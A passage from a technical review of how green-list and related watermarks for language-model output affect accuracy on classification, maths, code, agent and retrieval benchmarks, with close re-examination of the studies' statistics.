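The 70% column is a fairer guide to long text, because the detector already caught every long-form answer there at a strict threshold. Scores in that column were 9% lower for long-form answers and 13% lower for summaries. For factual recall, F1 fell by 23% even though the detector caught none of the answers.

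Instruction following is still the outlier, with a loss of 65% even at the lower target. To check GPT-4's judgments, Tu and colleagues asked three people to compare 100 replies from each of five versions of the model, four of them watermarked. Their preferences gave similar win rates, and each person agreed substantially with GPT-4. But a win rate exaggerates small differences, because a slightly worse reply counts as a full loss.

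But some of the watermarked replies were plainly bad. When asked to name famous actors who started on Broadway, the model without a watermark listed Hugh Jackman, Audra McDonald and Idina Menzel. With the KGW watermark, its reply began with an ungrammatical sentence about "a very successful list actors" and named nobody in the excerpt the paper prints.

No scheme did best on every task. On Llama2-7B-chat at the 95% target, a scheme that uses one fixed green list for every token kept the most factual accuracy, scoring 13.6 against 7.7 for soft KGW. But it gave the worst long-form answers, scoring 5.2 against 9.9.

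### Three watermarks, nine datasets

Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2024), in *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks*, tried harder to explain the losses as well as measure them. They compared three relatives of the green-list watermark:

- KGW itself.
- EWD, from *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, which writes text by KGW's rule but gives high-entropy tokens more weight in detection. It can therefore reach the same detection rate with a smaller δ.
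- SIR, which derives the green list from the meaning of the preceding text, so that a paraphrase is less likely to erase the watermark. Its γ stays close to 0.5.

To compare the watermarks at equal detection rates, Ajith and colleagues generated 50-token texts from web-page openings. For each of four values of γ, they looked for the δ at which the detector caught 50%, 75% or 95% of the texts with a false-positive rate of 1%, and they called these settings light, moderate and heavy. Several pairs of γ and δ can give the same detection rate, so they kept the pair that raised perplexity least. For KGW at the moderate setting, this gave a γ of 0.1 and a δ of about 2 for LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B, and a γ of 0.25 and a δ of 1.21 for OPT 6.8B.

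Detecting a watermark in only 50 tokens is hard. The detector's z-score grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so a detector that catches a watermark half the time at 50 tokens should catch it roughly 99% of the time at 200 tokens of similar text. Even the light setting could be enough for a provider that only needs to mark longer passages.

The nine datasets have different metrics and different scores for guessing, so the study converts everything into a normalised score:

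normalised score = (watermarked score − random score) / (clean score − random score)

A score of 1 means the watermark did no harm, and 0 means the watermarked model did no better than chance. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly without the watermark and 74% with it. Guessing gives 50%, so the normalised score is (74 − 50)/(80 − 50), or 0.8. A "20% drop" in this study can therefore mean a loss of 6 percentage points in accuracy. The formula also magnifies noise when the unwatermarked model is barely better than chance, because the denominator is small.

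Ajith and colleagues summarise the average losses as 10–20% for classification, about 7% for multiple choice, 10–15% for short answers and 5–15% for long ones. Those ranges are meant to cover all three watermarks. Averaging the datasets in each category gives these normalised scores for KGW alone, at the moderate setting:

| Kind of task | OPT 6.8B | LLaMA 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (sentiment, yes/no questions, entailment) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
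| Multiple choice (everyday reasoning) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Short answers (reading comprehension) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| Long answers (translation) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The 1.13 comes from a single dataset, DROP, on which Mistral supposedly did 29% better with KGW than without it. EWD generates text by the same rule, and with a slightly smaller δ it made Mistral 7% worse on DROP. A watermark is unlikely to improve reading comprehension at one δ and harm it at a slightly smaller one, so the gain is probably an artefact, and individual figures in such tables can be badly wrong.

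Watermarking harmed short answers less than Ajith and colleagues had expected. They used greedy decoding, and at most steps the top token's logit was far above nearly all the others, so adding δ to another token's logit seldom changed which token the model chose.

Translation scores measure overlap with a reference translation and can miss errors of meaning. One headline in the test data says that an MP asked Brigitte Grouwels to resign. LLaMA 7B translated this correctly into French without a watermark. With a moderate KGW watermark, it wrote that the minister herself was asking to be relieved of her duties. The paper prints several such pairs, but they are anecdotes, and in one the unwatermarked translation changes the year 2021 to 2011.

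SIR did worst in almost every comparison. LLaMA 7B kept 92% of its normalised score with KGW and 79% with SIR. Ajith and colleagues suspected that SIR's γ of 0.5 was the cause, since that value makes two competing tokens most likely to land on different lists. But when they ran KGW and EWD with the same γ, both still scored 90%, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

### One green list for every question

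Classification suffers more than translation, even though it needs only a single word, because of the prompt. If every question in a test ends with "Answer:", KGW's hash has the same input every time, so the same labels are green for all the questions. Over a long text, the effects of chance even out across many draws, but here a single draw applies to the whole test.

BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, shows how much depends on that draw. For OPT 6.8B at the moderate setting, γ is 0.25, so each of the two labels is green with probability 0.25:

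| Green labels | Probability | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% | None |
| Both | 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% | None |
| Only one particular label | 0.25 × 0.75 = 18.75% | Falls to the level of guessing |
| Only the other label | 0.25 × 0.75 = 18.75% | Rises (see below) |

Ajith and colleagues report a 19% chance that the watermark reduces OPT to random accuracy, which matches the third row. Their general formula depends only on how many labels are green, not on which ones, so for one green label out of two it gives 37.5%, the sum of the last two rows.

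The score in the fourth row follows from OPT's expected normalised score on BoolQ, which is 0.86. The first two rows contribute 0.625, since nothing changes in those cases, and the third contributes about zero. The fourth must contribute the remaining 0.235, which requires a score of about 1.25. Presumably OPT favours one answer too strongly, and a push towards the other corrects this. Most keys have no effect, nearly a fifth make the model useless at this task, and the same proportion improve its score, so no individual key produces the mean loss of 14%.

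The collapse also happens only if the model is unsure of its answers. With δ at 1.21, the watermark can't change the result if the model gives its preferred answer a probability above 77%, so a model that is 95% sure of its answers would get the same score under every key. OPT must have been below 77% on a great many questions.

The effect is clearest with a stronger watermark. At the heavy setting, SIR's normalised score is exactly 0.50 for all three models on both of the two-label tasks, BoolQ and the sentiment test. With γ at 0.5, the two labels share a colour half the time, and the model then works normally. When the colours differ, a large enough δ makes the model give the green label to every question, which on average is no better than guessing. The normalised score is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it averages 0.50.

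On tasks with more than two labels, accuracy can fall well below chance. CB, an entailment test, has three labels, and one of them, "Neither", is correct for only 6% of the examples. If only "Neither" is green, which happens 14% of the time when γ is 0.25, the watermark pushes the model towards this rarely correct label.

A company that sorts thousands of customer reviews with one prompt template would have the same problem as these tests. A longer hash window would help only if it reached back past the fixed wording at the end of the prompt. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also ended their TriviaQA prompt with "Answer:" for all 50,000 questions, but TriviaQA is less vulnerable because its answers begin with so many different words that no single green word could decide the score.

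### Why long options keep their order

In the multiple-choice tests, the program scores each option by the average probability the model assigns to that option's tokens and picks the highest-scoring one, so the model never writes an answer. Ajith and colleagues applied the watermark's δ to those probabilities and found that the ranking of the options often stayed the same.

The options are long, averaging 34 words in HellaSwag and 17 in PIQA. A one-word option is either green or red, so it gets the full boost or none. In an option of 34 tokens, the green share is usually close to γ. With γ at 0.25, its standard deviation is 7 percentage points, compared with 43 for a single token. Every long option therefore gets about the same boost, so the ranking stays the same. In HellaSwag, rankings were indeed more stable for questions with longer options.

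Fernandez and colleagues had left out such tests on the grounds that a watermark affects only sampling, which is a good objection. A chatbot answers a multiple-choice question with a letter or a short phrase, and a letter after a fixed prompt is much closer to the BoolQ case. The small losses in this category are therefore little reassurance about multiple-choice exams.

### Do stronger models lose less?

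Ajith and colleagues repeated their tests on two stronger models, LLaMA 13B and Llama 2 7B. KGW's average normalised score rose from 0.92 to 0.94 on LLaMA 13B and 0.93 on Llama 2 7B, and SIR's rose from 0.79 to 0.86 and 0.88. They took this as some evidence that the damage shrinks as models improve.

For KGW, the whole gain comes from classification, where the average rose from 0.88 to 0.94 and 0.95. This fits the arithmetic above, because a watermark is less likely to change a label that the model gives a higher probability. On short answers, the average fell from 0.90 to 0.86 and 0.83. Strong models have more correct answers to lose, and on reading comprehension these two strong models also lost a larger share of them.

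### Two studies, two very different losses

Each of the two large studies describes one of its settings as 95% detection. At those settings, soft KGW lowered Llama2-7B-chat's overall score by 62% in WaterBench, and heavy KGW lowered LLaMA 7B's by 14% in the tests by Ajith and colleagues.

Ajith and colleagues write that Tu and colleagues chose γ and δ arbitrarily among the pairs that reach the target, and that this limits how far the findings apply in practice. The criticism is accurate but limited. Tu and colleagues say they tested only one combination for each watermark, the one that needed the smallest change from the default values.

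Yet the choice of γ can't account for much of the gap, at least at moderate strength. When Ajith and colleagues replaced their own choice for LLaMA 7B with a γ of 0.5, KGW's average score fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. The detection targets probably matter more. One study's target was 95% detection at a 1% false-positive rate in 50 tokens of free-flowing prose, while the other's was 95% detection at z = 4, averaged over tasks that include two-token answers. The models, datasets and metrics differ too. Ajith and colleagues also made their criticism even though they picked their own parameters by perplexity, which they then concluded does not predict the loss on tasks.

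### Tests on newer models

*WaterSearch*, which proposes generating several watermarked continuations and keeping the best, comes closest to repeating WaterBench on a newer model. It reruns the WaterBench tasks at the 95% target, adds a second code task, and includes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alongside the two original models. With soft KGW, Qwen scored 6.4 on open-ended instructions and 36.1 on reasoning over documents, compared with 0.6 and 14.4 for Llama2-7B-chat. The main comparison has no row for Qwen without a watermark, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from resistance to the watermark and how much from Qwen being a better model.

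*LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized* (2026) uses two of the same data sources, ELI5 for long-form answers and Multi-News for summaries, with the newer Qwen3-8B. KGW barely changed the ROUGE-L scores, which were 24.5 with and without the watermark on ELI5, and 24.1 with it and 24.0 without it on Multi-News. The detector scored a watermarked text above an unwatermarked one more than 99% of the time. A watermark can evidently be detected in long answers without halving their scores, as happened with long text in WaterBench, though overlap with a reference is a weak test of whether those answers are true.

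Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested different watermarks on different models and judged the watermarks not ready for deployment. Usefulness fell moderately to significantly, depending on the watermark and the model.

Other recent comparisons cover fewer kinds of task or reuse the old models. *OpenStamp* (2026), a watermark for models whose weights are public, caused no statistically detectable loss on BoolQ, HellaSwag and the science exam ARC-Challenge, but it was tested on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Gloaguen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, but only on mathematics and code.

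Newer results on fixed-choice answers conflict. *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (2025) compares two schemes on mathematics, everyday reasoning, software function calls and four language versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. Both schemes did relatively well on MMLU, which the paper attributes to answers being restricted to letters such as A, B or C. A restricted format prevents garbled answers, but with a green list the answer can also depend on which options happen to be on the list, as it can on BoolQ.

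*DenMark* (2026) found a large loss on such tests for LLaDA1.5-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in the tokens of a text in stages instead of strictly from left to right. A version of KGW adapted to this process lowered accuracy from 64.0% to 52.6% on MMLU and from 84.3% to 73.6% on ARC-Challenge. It lowered accuracy by only 4.4 points on GSM8K, where the model has to work through a calculation. The paper's own watermark caused almost no loss on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on GSM8K.

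## Mathematics and code

Mathematics problems and programming tasks test accuracy more strictly than translations or summaries do, because a nearly correct answer scores zero. A script compares the model's final number with the correct one, or runs the generated program against unit tests, which check that given inputs produce the right outputs.

The usual score for code is pass@1, the probability that a single generated program passes every test for its problem. Researchers often generate many programs per problem and average the results to get a steadier estimate. Under pass@5, a problem counts as solved if at least one of five programs passes.

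### How one token breaks a program

Much code and arithmetic is as predictable as the `for` loop that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used as their example of low entropy. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a model's solution to a GSM8K problem about two people who use a quarter and a half of a 364-yard skein of yarn. The model can word its working in many ways, but after it writes "91 + 182 =", only 273 is correct.

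In *Who Wrote this Code?*, Taehyun Lee and colleagues give an example of a watermark breaking a program by changing one token. The model's top choice after `return` in one HumanEval problem was `sum`, which also appears in the reference solution. KGW had put `sum` on the red list and `mean` on the green list, so the model wrote `mean` and the program failed.

A mistake in a calculation is easier to repair than one in a program written in a single pass, because the model can check the calculation after reaching an answer. In the yarn problem, for example, the model reaches 273 and then checks it by taking three quarters of 364.

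### How large a difference has to be

Each of HumanEval's 164 problems is worth 0.6 percentage points, so sampling noise alone can shift a score by several points. For two unrelated runs with a success rate p on n problems, the difference should stay within about 2√(2p(1 − p)/n) in 95% of cases:

| Benchmark | Problems | Typical score | Noise in a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 50% | 11 points |
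| MBPP | 500 | 35% | 6 points |
| AIME, 1983–2024 | 993 | 70% | 4 points |
| GSM8K, small model | 1,319 | 80% | 3 points |
| GSM8K, strong model | 1,319 | 94% | 2 points |

AIME is a competition for strong high-school students. The AIME problem count comes from *KisMATH* (2025) and the GSM8K problem count from *SPOT* (2026), both papers on mathematical reasoning.

These limits overstate the noise, because both runs use the same problems and a model will usually solve an easy problem both times. A difference above the limit is unlikely to be due to chance. A smaller difference may still be real, but showing that would require item-by-item results, which papers rarely publish.

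### Marking only the uncertain tokens

Lee and colleagues proposed the main remedy for code, Selective Watermarking via Entropy Thresholding, or SWEET. It adds a condition to KGW:

1. At each step, the program computes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities.
2. If the entropy is at or below a threshold τ (tau), the program samples the token as usual.
3. If the entropy is above τ, the program splits the vocabulary and adds δ to the green tokens' logits, as KGW does.
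4. The detector recomputes the entropy at every position and ignores all tokens at or below τ.

The detector then calculates KGW's usual z-score from the remaining tokens.

Lee and colleagues tried entropy thresholds from 0.3 to 1.2. A choice between a token with 95% probability and one with 5% has an entropy of 0.2 (using natural logarithms), so all of these thresholds leave it unmarked. A threshold of 1.2 also leaves a choice among three equally likely tokens unmarked (entropy 1.1), but not a choice among four (1.4).

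Ignoring the near-certain tokens also makes detection easier. The reference solutions in the three main benchmarks average only 57 tokens. If 14 of those tokens have many equally likely options and the rest are certain, a watermark with γ = 0.25 and δ = 3 turns about 87% of the 14 green, nearly 9 more tokens than chance would. This surplus gives a z-score of 2.7 over all 57 tokens, but 5.4 over the 14 alone.

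The main tests used StarCoder, an open code model with about 15 billion parameters, at a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 0.95. Lee and colleagues varied γ from 0.1 to 0.5 and δ from 0.5 to 4. They then picked the setting with the best pass@1 among those with an AUC of at least 0.9. The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a watermarked program above a human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The brackets show the share of watermarked programs caught at a false-positive rate below 5%:

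| Benchmark | No watermark | KGW | SWEET |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4 | 25.3 (65%) | 32.6 (84%) |
| MBPP | 37.8 | 24.2 (72%) | 33.2 (55%) |
| DS-1000 (data science) | 26.3 | 8.6 (79%) | 18.8 (65%) |
| HumanEval in Java | 31.5 | 9.5 (87%) | 22.6 (88%) |

The results for the first three benchmarks use 20 or 40 generated programs per problem, which keeps the sampling noise in these differences below 2 points. The Java results use only five per problem, so the noise could reach 5 points. KGW's losses are larger than the noise in every row, while SWEET's 0.8-point loss on HumanEval could be chance.

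The MBPP and DS-1000 rows overstate SWEET's advantage, because KGW's detector caught more programs there. Java gives the fairest comparison because the detection rates are almost equal. On Java, KGW lost 22 points and SWEET lost 9, so the threshold greatly reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. On MBPP, Lee and colleagues also compared settings at which each scheme lost roughly a tenth of its pass@1. At those settings, SWEET's detector caught 59% of programs and KGW's caught 18%.

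Llama 2 13B, a newer general-purpose model, gave a similar result. Its HumanEval score fell from 17.3% to 9.2% with KGW and to 15.5% with SWEET, both at AUCs just above 0.9.

Longer programs are easier to watermark. Each of ClassEval's 100 tasks requires writing an entire Python class, and the reference solutions average 352 tokens. An instruction-tuned StarCoder's pass@5 fell from 14% to 12% with KGW and to 13% with SWEET, but these losses of one or two tasks are well within noise. The detectors identified 84% of the programs watermarked with KGW and 92% of those watermarked with SWEET.

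### When too few tokens qualify

Raising the threshold τ exempts more tokens from watermarking but leaves fewer to carry the watermark. With γ at 0.25 and δ at 3, Lee and colleagues found that pass@1 kept rising towards the unwatermarked score as they raised τ. Detection improved at first, as near-certain tokens were excluded from the count, and then declined.

Detection becomes impossible when very few tokens qualify, as with the very short answers in WaterBench. When γ is 0.25, a program with only five qualifying tokens cannot reach z = 4 even if all five are green.

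SWEET's detector also needs a language model to recompute the entropy, and ideally the original prompt, whereas KGW's needs only the key. When Lee and colleagues replaced the real prompts with generic ones, SWEET's detection got worse but was still better than KGW's. Using Llama 2 7B for detection worked almost as well as using the 13B model that wrote the code.

Much of the remaining signal sits in variable names, which a user can easily change. Renaming every variable lowered SWEET's AUC to about 0.8.

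Unlike KGW, the distribution-preserving watermark EXP-Edit preserved accuracy on code but was hard to detect. In tests by Lee and colleagues, it scored 33.6% pass@1 on HumanEval, compared with 33.4% without a watermark, but its detection AUC was 0.49, about chance. Raising the temperature to 1.0 increased the AUC to 0.73. However, even without a watermark, the higher temperature cut pass@1 to 18.3%, a bigger drop than KGW caused.

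*Optimizing Token Choice for Code Watermarking* (2025) uses reinforcement learning instead of a fixed rule to choose tokens. It reports a HumanEval pass@1 of 62.7%, compared with 58.1% to 61.7% for other watermarks, including SWEET. The lead over the best of these is fewer than two problems, and the detection AUC is only 0.78.

### Lowering δ on a small model

Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, compared seven watermark configurations on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Their own scheme, VOW, is a green-list watermark that lets an organisation test a document without showing it to the provider. These are the scores on GSM8K, with four worked examples in each prompt, and on HumanEval, with none:

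| Watermark | GSM8K | HumanEval | Net loss on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 54.9 | – |
| VOW, δ = 3.0 | 78.0 | 50.0 | 8 programs |
| VOW, δ = 2.5 | 78.5 | 53.7 | 2 programs |
| KGW, LeftHash | 75.6 | 45.7 | 15 programs |
| KGW, SelfHash | 74.4 | 47.0 | 13 programs |
| UPV | 79.0 | 50.0 | 8 programs |
| RDF | 2.4 | 3.7 | 84 programs |
| PDW | 1.4 | 0.0 | 90 programs |

LeftHash is standard KGW hashing one preceding token, and SelfHash hashes four tokens, including the candidate. Both used γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, while VOW used γ = 0.5. UPV uses neural networks to build the green list and detect the watermark.

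On GSM8K, both KGW variants lost more than chance would explain, and VOW's loss of 3.1 points at the higher δ is borderline. On HumanEval, none of the green-list schemes lost as much as 11 points, so no single result there is conclusive. However, every score fell on both benchmarks.

Lowering δ from 3.0 to 2.5 gave VOW seven more correct answers on GSM8K and six more working programs. Gains this small could be due to chance, but theory also predicts an improvement. When the model is nearly certain of a token and the alternatives are split evenly between those the watermark favors and those it doesn't, a δ of 3 multiplies the error rate by about 5.5, and a δ of 2.5 by about 3.6. The detection rate fell only slightly, from 99.4% to 98.7%, at a nominal rate of one false alarm per 100,000 texts.

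Those detection rates come from 200-token continuations of news-like web text, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Like the comparison by Gloaguen and colleagues, they do not measure how many of the programs or worked solutions a detector would catch. Luan and colleagues also do not report the temperature for the GSM8K and HumanEval tests, which makes the losses harder to compare with theory.

The ranking of the schemes is also puzzling, because KGW did worse than VOW in the tests. For a correct token with a 95% probability, the same arithmetic predicts an average loss of 14 points from VOW at a δ of 3 and fewer than 5 from KGW at its settings. Luan and colleagues note that the schemes build their green lists and sample tokens differently, so the table is better evidence about these particular implementations than about the best value of δ.

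RDF's collapse is even harder to reconcile with theory, because RDF is supposed to preserve the model's distribution. EXP-Edit, which comes from the same original paper, did not reduce StarCoder's performance. RDF's text also had a perplexity of 23.7, compared with 5.1 for unwatermarked text, which suggests a fault in the implementation or its settings. PDW embeds a cryptographic signature that needs about 1,000 tokens, so it is poorly suited to short programs.

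### Leaving the reasoning unmarked

Reasoning models write a long chain of working before they answer. A wrong token in the working could spoil everything after it, so Liu and colleagues designed a watermark, ReasonMark, that begins only once the working is complete. It uses the working to guide how strongly it marks the answer:

1. The model reasons without a watermark until it produces the marker that ends its working.
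2. The program scores tokens by how persistently they ranked among the model's likely choices, with extra weight for steps where the probabilities shifted sharply or two tokens were in close competition.
3. It takes the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and finds the direction along which they vary most.
4. As the model writes its answer, the program makes the usual green and red lists. It adds 1.5 + 3s to each green token's logit, where s is the similarity between the token's embedding and that direction.
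5. After each new token, it shifts the direction slightly towards that token's embedding.

A green token with a similarity of 0.2 gets a boost of 2.1, while one with a similarity of −0.1 gets 1.2. The detector only counts green tokens, as in KGW, so it doesn't need to recalculate the boosts.

Liu and colleagues tested two open models with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They set δ to 2 for the schemes that use it and averaged several runs, but they do not give the number of runs or the temperature. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the detector's AUC in brackets, also in per cent:

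| Watermark | AIME, Qwen3 | AIME, DeepSeek | GSM8K, Qwen3 | GSM8K, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 71.5 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| ReasonMark | 69.9 (100) | 71.3 (100) | 94.0 (96) | 95.1 (97) |
| EWD | 69.5 (100) | 71.0 (100) | 93.7 (96) | 94.8 (96) |
| KGW | 69.2 (98) | 70.7 (98) | 93.0 (94) | 94.2 (95) |
| SWEET | 66.0 (100) | 67.3 (100) | 93.7 (93) | 94.8 (93) |
| Unbiased | 65.5 (86) | 66.8 (86) | 92.2 (81) | 93.2 (81) |
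| Unigram (one fixed green list) | 56.0 (93) | 57.4 (94) | 93.9 (83) | 94.9 (83) |
| SynthID | 52.3 (83) | 53.7 (84) | 90.5 (74) | 91.5 (75) |

ReasonMark was the most accurate watermark in all four columns, but its lead was tiny. The headline gain of 0.67 points matches its lead over KGW on AIME with the DeepSeek model. That lead amounts to about seven problems and is well below the 4-point limit. Its lead over EWD in the same test was 0.3 points.

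Liu and colleagues describe conventional schemes as marking the whole output, including the reasoning. If so, using KGW with a δ of 2 throughout a long chain of reasoning lowered these models' accuracy by about a point, and leaving the reasoning unmarked could recover no more than that. On GSM8K, KGW raised the share of wrong answers from 6% to 7% for Qwen3-32B, and from 19% to 24% for the 3-billion-parameter model that Luan and colleagues tested. A larger model is probably more certain of each step, and a reasoning model has more chances to catch its mistakes.

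Some of the larger losses conflict with theory. SWEET marks only some of the tokens that KGW marks, so it should do less harm at the same δ. On AIME, however, SWEET lost 4 points and KGW lost less than 1, though this gap is within the noise of a single run.

SynthID lost nearly 18 points on AIME, which is far too much to be noise. In theory, neither the two-candidate version of SynthID nor the Unbiased scheme, which lost 4 to 5 points, should lower average accuracy. Reused random numbers could explain the losses, since long calculations often repeat the same short phrases. Liu and colleagues don't specify which version of SynthID they ran, so its loss could also come from a larger tournament or a mistake in the code.

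ReasonMark's similarity rule does little to protect individual numbers. If "91" is red and "92" is green, "92" may get an especially large boost, because similar numbers tend to have similar embeddings. Liu and colleagues argue that the weaker boosts for unrelated green tokens limit the damage when a good token is red, but that doesn't help against a plausible wrong number. The accuracy of the final answer probably depends more on the model being almost certain of a result it has already worked out.

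ReasonMark also took about 8% longer per token than unwatermarked generation, and it works only with models that separate their reasoning from their answers. It doesn't watermark the reasoning, so a user who copies it gets text with no watermark. Checking only the final number doesn't show whether the working is sound, and Rieff and colleagues found that watermarks can damage the reasoning in medical answers even when accuracy holds.

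### Other recent tests on code

Three further papers from 2026 show how much the loss of accuracy varies with the scheme. *RMCW* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MBPP, where every watermark lowered pass@1. Gumbel-max sampling scored 36.6%, KGW 35.7% and the paper's own method 34.5%, but these differences are too small to rank the three. A watermark based on pseudorandom error-correcting codes scored 13.3%, a difference far larger than the noise.

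*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) watermarked eight mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Average accuracy on GSM8K stayed within 0.8 points of the original models' scores, while average accuracy on HumanEval fell by 1.8 points, or about three programs. All eight models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on HumanEval. One such loss would mean little, but if the watermark had no effect, all eight scores would fall only about once in 256 tries. The losses are modest compared with those from ordinary fine-tuning without a watermark, which lowered GSM8K scores by 2.5 to 4.3 points.

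The same trade-off occurs in diffusion language models. *TIDEmark* (2026) reports that LLaDA-Instruct scored 30.5% on HumanEval with its watermark, but the detector caught only 24% of the programs at a 5% false-positive rate. With a competing scheme, dgMARK, detection rose to 81%, but the model scored 22.0%, which is 14 fewer correct programs. The newer LLaDA 2.1 scored 77% and 79% with two versions of TIDEmark, but the detector caught only 15% of the output.

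*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found a small average drop in accuracy on its benchmarks at a temperature of 0.1, with no clear pattern across models or settings. It warns that a watermark must distort the model's probabilities heavily to leave a signal at such a low temperature. *ArcMark* (2026) reports comparable HumanEval scores with and without its watermark, but it uses pass@5, which is more lenient than pass@1.

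### Agents and tool calls

An agent works through a series of actions, such as editing files or calling software tools, and a bad choice early can make later steps useless. In *Disappearing Ink* (2025), a coding agent running on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 44% of 50 real software problems without a watermark, but only 26% and 16% at KGW's two most detectable settings. With so few problems, noise could account for a difference of up to 20 points, so only the 28-point drop is clearly larger than noise.

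Logs of an agent's work often record only its actions and omit most of the watermarked tokens behind them, so some researchers watermark the choice of action directly. In *TRACE*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of doing this on ToolBench, where agents call online services, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. A red–green watermark, which favours a secret subset of the available actions, lowered the success rate by up to 8.1 points. Their own scheme, which applies Gumbel-max sampling to actions, matched the unwatermarked agent.

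Small losses in accuracy compound over the decisions in a task, as they do over the tokens of a long answer. Gao and colleagues counted 23 to 25 decisions in a typical ALFWorld task. If an agent needed 24 correct decisions in a row, lowering its success rate on each from 99% to 98% would cut its chance of finishing from 79% to 62%. Real agents can often undo a mistake, so the loss would usually be smaller.

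Like token watermarks, TRACE depends on entropy. Gao and colleagues prove that the expected signal from each decision is at least half that decision's entropy, and falls to zero when the agent is certain. ToolBench tasks averaged only about 1.4 decisions with more than one available tool, so a detector must combine evidence from many tasks to identify the agent.

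## Facts copied from a supplied text

Many AI products answer from documents instead of relying on what a model learned in training. A search assistant, for example, finds passages relevant to a question and puts them in the prompt for the model to use. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Because the right date or name is already in the prompt, the model should assign it a probability of nearly 1, and a moderate watermark should rarely change it.

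Ye and colleagues tested how accurately watermarked models copy facts from a supplied text in October 2026, and found that accuracy fell with every watermark they tried. When the KGW watermark was strong enough for a detector to catch 90% of the answers, about 13 more answers in 100 were wrong. Their work built on *Factuality Beyond Coherence* (2025), a study of medical text by Hastuti and colleagues. Ye and colleagues say that the earlier study did not isolate how much the watermark contributed to the errors.

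### A thousand pairs of answers

The test passages came from Wikipedia articles linked to the Natural Questions benchmark. Ye and colleagues used software to find the facts in each passage and kept passages with at least three facts of the same type. Each question asks for one or more of those facts. There are 250 questions for each of four types:

- numerical facts, such as "78 mg/dL"
- identifiers, such as the stock symbol "AAPL" or the case name "Doe v. Smith"
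- temporal facts, such as "May 12"
- qualitative facts, such as "relatively minor"

An answer counted as wrong if it omitted a required fact, changed a value or added a claim that contradicted the passage. Scoring for the first three types of fact used exact matching where possible, but accepted equivalent date formats and unit spellings. Annotators labelled the qualitative facts, the researchers checked samples by hand, and no language model decided the main scores.

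One wrong fact makes the whole answer wrong, so the error rate per fact can be much lower than the error rate per answer. If every answer needed three facts and the errors were independent, a loss of 12.9 points from a perfect score would mean that about 4.5% of the facts were wrong.

The main measure, which the paper calls the net factual accuracy decrease, is the percentage of answers that changed from right to wrong in the paired comparison minus the percentage that changed from wrong to right. For the Unbiased watermark at a 90% detection rate, these were 7.1% and 3.5%, a net decrease of 3.6 percentage points.

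The paper's 95% confidence interval for this result, 3.1 to 3.9 points, is too narrow. 71 answers changed in one direction and 35 in the other, so the standard error is about √(71 + 35), or 10 answers, and the interval should run from about 1.6 to 5.6 points. The interval for the MorphMark watermark is also too narrow, while the one for TextSeal is about right. The Unbiased watermark's loss is still 3.5 standard errors from zero, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain it.

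The paper also omits a more basic figure, the accuracy of the unwatermarked models. Since 4.3% of answers went from wrong to right under MorphMark, at least that many must have been wrong without it. But readers cannot tell whether a 13-point loss took a model from 95% to 82% or from 70% to 57%.

### Losses at equal detection rates

These are the net losses from six watermarks on Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, at a 1% false-positive rate:

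| Watermark | 50% detected | 90% detected | 98% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 |
| KGW | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| GumbelSoft | 2.0 | 8.3 | 18.2 |
| DiPmark | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

GumbelSoft is a variant of Gumbel-max that gives more varied answers. In a further test at 90% detection, MorphMark, which adjusts its strength during generation, lost 12.1 points, while TextSeal, which applies Gumbel-max with two alternating keys, lost 3.9.

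Raising KGW's detection rate from 90% to 98% lowered accuracy by another 9.4 points. A provider that needed to detect only half of such short answers would lose about 2 points of accuracy.

The results were similar on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, where KGW lost 14.4 and 13.7 points at 90% detection. The largest of the three models lost about as much as the other two.

Some of the figures are more alike than they should be. At 50% detection, DiPmark, Gumbel-max and the SynthID-style scheme lost between 0.5 and 0.8 points on all three models. A loss of 0.6 points is a net loss of six correct answers, and chance should typically move such a result by at least 0.25 points, but the nine results vary by only about 0.1 points. Using the same questions throughout may have reduced the variation. Interpolating between the eight strengths that the researchers ran for each scheme could also have reduced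 it, though the paper doesn't mention any interpolation.

With KGW, accuracy fell most for numerical and temporal facts. Strict scoring can't fully explain this, because identifiers also had to match exactly and their accuracy fell less. Numbers may be more vulnerable because many nearby values are also plausible. In one example, the passage gives a patient's glucose readings as 145–162, 210 and 78. The watermarked answer gives 145–160, 200–210 and 73, which are wrong but look just as plausible.

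### Why SWEET did no better than KGW

Here SWEET lost slightly more than KGW on all three models at all three detection rates, even though it leaves low-entropy tokens unmarked, which might be expected to protect copied facts. On code, it greatly reduced KGW's losses.

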